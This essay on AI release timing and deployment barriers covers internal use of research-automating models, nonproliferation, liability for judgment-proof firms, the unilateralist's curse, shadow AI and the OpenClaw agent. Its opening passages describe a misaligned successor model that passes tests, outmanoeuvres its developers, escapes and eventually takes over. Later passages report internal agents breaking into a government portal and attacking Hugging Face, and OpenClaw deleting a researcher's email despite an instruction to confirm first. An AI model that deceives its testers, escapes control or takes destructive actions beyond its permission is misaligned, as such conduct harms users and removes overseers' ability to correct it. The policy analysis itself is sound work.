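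In this loop the catastrophe follows a public release, but the author thinks testing models before release comes too late, because the new model's goals depend on the model that did the research. A successor that could take over may also be able to appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people who decide on its release. It could escape, or someone could steal it. Even a company with doubts would face pressure to release such a useful system before its competitors did. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a model automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, and by December the leaders of the company and the government defer to the successor. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, long after anyone could have intervened.

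If slow deployment leaves the public with only much weaker models, legislators and journalists learn late what AI can do, and outside researchers can't study the strongest models or use them for safety work. Giving chosen partners access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, provides some of the benefits of wider release, but the author thinks most are still lost.

The author therefore recommends that developers and governments not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. If a model can nearly automate AI research, the author would have companies release it to the public before using it internally for that research, which reverses the normal order.

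One weakness of this argument is that public use may not expose a misaligned model. A model that can fool its developer's testers may also fool millions of customers, although their requests are far more varied than any test. The author also worries that making developers liable for harm would delay releases but not internal use, because internal use does no direct harm. Two incidents that came to light later suggest that internal use can do direct harm. OpenAI's internal agents broke into an Australian government portal and attacked Hugging Face, and California is suing the company over the attack on Hugging Face.

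### The author's doubts

Misuse is the most obvious reason to delay a release. The author concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short run, is unsure about its effect over the next one to five years, and thinks it probably does harm in the long run. People learn what a model can do by using it, and a wider release gives more defenders access. If every release comes late and some bring big jumps in capability, society may be less prepared than if models had improved steadily.

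Attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, but a model can refuse dangerous biology questions without hampering many defenders. A model that refuses to look for software flaws also hampers the people trying to fix them.

The author thought Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, since the model posed little risk of a global catastrophe. The strongest evidence against that judgment is how software makers used their head start.

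The author thinks the biggest downside of public release is plausibly that it speeds up rivals' research. Competitors can shorten the leader's lead by using a released model to automate their own research, or by training their models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. A developer nine months ahead could spend some of that time on safety work, but one that is only a month ahead might feel unable to spend any. Safeguards that block using a model for frontier AI research would reduce the problem, and Anthropic has begun to try them. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this downside, but is "far from confident".

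Bostrom (2026) takes a different view of timing in a working paper that weighs the interests of people alive today. He finds that, under many assumptions, it is best to move quickly to general AI capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. This is compatible with the blog post's proposal if the developer also stops using the model for research during the pause, but if research continues while the public waits, the pause is what the post warns against. Bostrom also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

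None of this applies directly to an agent that anyone can buy. In that case, slow adoption shifts power more gradually, because heavy users gain experience and income while others hold back.

### Whether a few actors are easier to watch

Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few actors, though they don't expect a takeover. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they criticise nonproliferation policies, which limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Examples are export controls, licences to build models, and bans on open-weight models.

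Some people think policies that restrict who can build capable models, such as licensing, are close to unenforceable. Many organisations already publish the code, data and methods needed to build these models, and the cost of training one is trivial for a state. Malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule. As training gets cheaper, a government would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the same restriction.

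They also think the policies create new dangers. If thousands of applications depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their staff have the deep access that safety research requires.

The usual reply is that a government could station inspectors at a handful of developers, but it couldn't inspect every laptop that runs an open-weight model. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to become superintelligent, but they accept that if it were going to, this difference would make nonproliferation appealing and possibly even necessary.

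The reply holds only if someone monitors the few actors with access to the agents. In 2026 that was only partly true, because regulators saw little of what developers found in their internal tests. Officials who decide in secret who gets a model also need oversight.

It also matters how long only a few actors have the most capable models. Open-weight models trailed the best public ones by months in 2026, so withholding a model gave its developer a temporary lead. A steady lead of, say, three months gives a company a business advantage, but the objection about power becomes much more serious if internal models speed up research so much that the lead grows with each generation. If the lead doubled with every new model, the company could eventually be beyond anyone's control.

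### Firms that can't pay for the harm they cause

The case for selection starts with *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), which analysed people and firms with too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 like one that costs $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that spending, and H the harm. Society does best if the firm minimises x + p(x)H. A firm that can lose no more than its assets, y, and is indifferent to risk will minimise x + p(x)y instead. If y is much smaller than H, the firm spends too little on care and may also take up an activity that does more harm than good.

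Suppose an agent would save a firm $100,000 a year but would have a 10% chance each year of doing $4 million of harm to outsiders. Paying a manager $50,000 to approve the agent's decisions would cut that chance to 1%. The firm must compensate any victims as far as it can.

| | Firm with $10 million | Firm with $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly gain, with approvals | $10,000 | $46,000 |
| Average yearly gain, without approvals | Loss of $300,000 | $60,000 |
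| What it chooses | Approvals | No approvals |
| Average yearly harm to outsiders | $40,000 | $400,000 |

The poorer firm makes more money from the agent and causes ten times as much harm. Suppose a new barrier, such as paperwork, costs any firm that uses the agent $20,000 a year. The richer, more careful firm would then lose $10,000 a year by using the agent, so it stops. The poorer firm would still gain $40,000 a year, so it keeps using the agent without approvals.

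The form of liability slightly changes which firms would buy approvals. Under strict liability, which the table assumes, approvals are worth buying only for a firm with more than about $556,000. Under negligence, if approvals counted as reasonable care, a firm with more than $500,000 would buy them to avoid all liability.

A firm with few assets can still be careful. A small accountancy practice, for example, may care far more about its reputation than about what a court could take from it. A big company can also be judgment-proof, and so weakly deterred, if it could cause more harm than it could pay for. Shavell gives the example of a utility with $100 million of assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The developer of a model that could cause a catastrophe is in the same position.

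### The unilateralist's curse

Carelessness can also come from honest mistakes about risk. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take an action that affects everyone, and each estimates the value of that action with some random error. Since any member can act alone, the most optimistic one decides the outcome.

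If each member has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one of N members takes it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the action's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone would wrongly take the action 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so rises to about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. In an example from the paper, many people could have released rabbits in Australia, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, who released a few for hunting in 1859.

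Under the paper's remedy, a "principle of conformity", people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone. They can share their reasons, follow a group decision, or require a larger estimated benefit before they act. In one version of the model, a member of a group of two should act only if the estimated value is above 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it is above 1.

Publishing a model's weights fits this account well, because one developer can do it against the judgment of all the others and nobody can undo it. Most uses of agents fit it badly. If ten retailers let agents pay refunds and one has misjudged the risk, that retailer's customers suffer and the other nine retailers are unaffected.

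A barrier reduces the curse only if it stops someone who would otherwise have acted. Randomly cutting the number of companies able to publish a dangerous model from ten to five lowers the chance of a release from 82% to 58%. If the barrier instead discourages the five companies with the most doubts about publishing, the chance stays at 82%, because those companies would have held back anyway.

The curse can also block good actions. If an action needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic member decides, as when one permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. A hospital that wants to use an agent may need the agreement of a regulator, an insurer, a professional body, a supplier and its own board. If the agent's true value is +1 and each of the five makes errors of the same size as before, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly refuse. Hospitals can therefore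 deploy agents too slowly even while people who need no one's consent deploy them too quickly.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, objects that acting without general consent has often been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. This is a fair objection to a general rule against acting alone, but it is weaker where a mistake is permanent, because many good outcomes may not make up for one very bad one.

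### When displaced work increases the total harm

Even if barriers remove careful firms first, the total harm may fall. Suppose eight careful firms use agents and each causes an expected harm of 1 per year, while two careless firms cause 5 each. The total is 18, and the average is 1.8 per firm. A barrier then makes six of the careful firms stop. The remaining two cause 2 in total and the careless firms still cause 10, so the total falls to 12, though the average rises to 3 per firm.

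The barrier reduces harm to outsiders by a third, although the average firm still using agents is more dangerous than before. Someone who looked only at those firms would miss that reduction and conclude that the barrier had made agents more dangerous.

The result changes if careless firms take over the work that the others gave up, which is called displacement. If a careless firm does the work of one careful firm, it causes a harm of 5 instead of 1. When careless firms take over a share d of the work of all six, the total is

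12 + 30d,

which passes 18 once d is above 20%. That threshold is simply the careful firms' harm divided by the careless firms' harm for the same work, or 1/5. It would be 50% if careless firms were only twice as harmful, and 5% if they were 20 times as harmful. The number of firms that drop out makes no difference.

This calculation assumes that work not given to an agent causes no harm, but employees still have to pay the refunds, and they can cause harm too. Suppose employees doing the work of one firm cause a harm of 0.5. The total is then 15 + 27d, and the threshold falls to about 11%. If employees cause as much harm as the careful firms' agents did, the barrier prevents no harm and any displacement increases the total.

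A barrier that also stops careless firms can still reduce risk even if more of the abandoned work moves to the firms that remain. If one of the two careless firms stops as well, the total falls to 7. The other would have to take over more than 31% of the abandoned work to bring the total back to 18. This again counts work done without agents as harmless.

The model leaves out what other firms learn from careful ones. Careful firms are probably the most likely to publish their methods, report faults to developers and give insurers useful records. If they leave, the remaining firms may cause more harm. But with no displacement, each careless firm's harm would have to rise from 5 to more than 8 for the total to exceed 18.

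### Staff who use AI without permission

Some displacement happens inside a single company, when it refuses an agent and its employees use one anyway. Surveys suggest that unapproved AI use is common. Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services, surveyed 6,000 full-time employees of large organisations in 12 countries in December 2025 and January 2026, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. More than 70% used AI every week. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports that between a fifth and a third of workers used AI outside the IT department's control.

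Some of these employees know they are breaking rules. In a survey by PagerDuty, a software company, two in three office professionals said they had used AI at work even though they knew company policy didn't allow it, and 53% had received informal advice to stop (TechRadar's *'Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability'*).

Some employees have no approved AI tool, or only a poor one. In a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees, described in HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*, 76% used AI tools they had found themselves, and 52% said their employer supplied none or only free ones. The Journal of Accountancy reports on a survey in which three-quarters of those using unapproved tools admitted to sharing possibly sensitive information with them. Yet 57% of these users said their direct manager knew and approved, so managers can allow what company policy forbids.

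Some workers respond to an unsatisfactory AI tool by doing the work by hand instead of finding another tool, so the work doesn't pass to a careless agent. Fortune (2026) reports that WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, surveyed 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries and found that 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand.

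In the model, six firms that banned agents would be no safer than before if their staff secretly gave agents a fifth of the work and were as careless as the careless firms. The surveys don't show whether that happens. They measure how many people use AI tools, not how much work they give them, and most of the questions are about AI tools in general. An employee who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot does less damage than an agent with access to the payment system. Several of the surveys also come from companies that sell to worried IT departments. A better test would compare unapproved use in similar firms with and without a ban.

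### How OpenClaw spread

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger needed nobody's approval to release OpenClaw, an AI agent he wrote as open-source software, which anyone can download and change. It runs on the user's own computer, takes orders through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and can read email, manage a calendar and run commands on the machine. Li reports in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that OpenClaw collected 80,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within days in late January 2026 and more than 260,000 by March. Stars are more like bookmarks than a count of users, but few programs have ever collected them so fast.

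Security problems followed almost at once. By February, a review of OpenClaw's add-on marketplace had found 341 malicious add-ons, which had compromised more than 9,000 installations. On Moltbook, a forum where such agents post to each other, researchers found an exposed database key that let anyone who had it rewrite the posts other people's agents were reading and acting on.

Organisations with a lot to lose responded by banning OpenClaw. The South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun did so, according to OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026). A Meta executive told staff to keep it off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*.

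In the same month, OpenClaw began deleting the email of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she had told it to confirm before acting. She had given it access to her real inbox after it worked well on a small test inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". Some accounts say it deleted the whole inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of messages.

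The real inbox was apparently too big to fit in the model's working memory. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that when this happens, an agent compresses its record of the session to continue. The compression seems to have removed the instruction to ask first.

The bans fit the selection argument, since big companies held back while individuals went ahead. But Yue studies AI safety for a living and called her own error a "rookie mistake". How careful people are depends on their circumstances as well as their character. An IT department might have let the agent read messages but not delete them, or kept a backup, while someone experimenting alone has to think of these precautions beforehand.

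OpenClaw's popularity is weak evidence of displacement, because most of its early users were probably not doing work that a cautious company had just refused to give to an agent. They wanted a new and useful program and would have wanted it regardless of what Naver decided. In the model, OpenClaw adds careless users without changing d. Its maintainers have since tried to make it safer, and version 2.0 in September changed its installation and security (InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026)).

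### Displacement in other fields

Economists have measured how much business shifted to unrestricted producers in several industries after a rule restricted others. David Wear and Brian Murray estimated that when the United States cut logging on federal land in the West around 1990, other North American forests replaced 84% of the lost softwood harvest. Tighter rules for banks after the 2008 financial crisis helped other, more lightly supervised lenders nearly double their share of American home loans between 2007 and 2015. Greg Buchak and colleagues attributed about 60% of that growth to regulation.

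Climate policy seems to cause much less displacement. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed 25 studies, mostly simulations, of what happens when some countries limit carbon emissions and others don't. On average, higher emissions elsewhere offset about 14% of the reduction. This figure measures displaced harm rather than displaced work, so the policy would make matters worse only if it exceeded 100%.

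A 2010 change to the painkiller OxyContin may have come close to that point. The manufacturer made the pills harder to crush, and so harder to abuse. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power found that each prescription opioid death this prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

When an organization restricts agents, whether their work moves to another provider should depend on how easily the customer can go elsewhere. Similarly, a steel plant is expensive to move, but a sawmill can buy logs from another forest and an addicted person can buy another drug. If a hospital won't let an agent set insulin doses on its wards, no careless competitor can do it instead. But patients can ask a general chatbot at home if the hospital won't let an agent answer their questions.

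Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in government. People turn to chatbots for help because tax and welfare rules are so complicated, but governments are slow to offer such services because they worry about the risks. They warn that if public agencies move too slowly, private companies may take over basic government functions with less accountability. Displacement is therefore likely to be high for advice and writing, and low for work inside an organisation's own systems unless staff ignore its rules.

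### Which barriers put off careless firms

Barriers differ in whom they discourage, and small changes in design can reverse the effect.

| Barrier | Whom it discourages most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance that depends on precautions | Careless firms | They pay more or get no cover |
| Approval based on evidence | Firms that can't show their agent works | They fail the review |
| Uncertain liability | Firms with a lot to lose | Firms with few assets risk little |
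| Blanket insurance exclusions | Firms that want to be able to pay | Precautions don't earn them cover |
| Paperwork at a fixed cost | Firms that already pay for precautions | They have less profit left to absorb it |
| Websites that block agents that identify themselves | Open developers | Disguised agents get through |

Clearer law can bring careful firms back. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of small drones, whose legal position in the United States was unclear until the Federal Aviation Administration set rules in 2016. The numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose quickly. Cheaper drones probably helped too, but a business that wants to obey the law can't easily start until it knows the rules.

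Insurance puts careless firms at a disadvantage only if they have to buy it, and they often won't buy it by choice. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who bought full cover against a $100,000 liability would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as many do for drivers. Shavell (2005) argues in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken it when they can't.

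For example, if an insurer can check that a manager approves the decisions of the agent with the $4 million risk, it can offer full cover for about $40,000 a year, ignoring its own costs. Both firms would then pay for approvals and insurance and still gain $10,000 each. If the insurer can't check, moral hazard raises the premium to $400,000, and neither firm uses the agent. Records of what an agent did make such checks easier, though Li warns that OpenClaw's audit trail was thin.

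A government could also require the approvals. The richer firm would carry on as before. The poorer one would gain $46,000 instead of $60,000, and the average harm it does would fall from $400,000 to $40,000. This does more good than the $20,000 of paperwork, which removed the careful firm without changing the careless one. Requiring every firm to hold $4 million in assets would also protect outsiders but, as Shavell points out, it would shut out small firms that are already careful.

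All these rules depend on finding the people they apply to. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish people who cause harm and can't pay from those whom nobody can identify. Compulsory insurance can deal with a small company that is easy to identify, but not with an anonymous person running an open-weight agent on a home computer, who won't apply for approval either.
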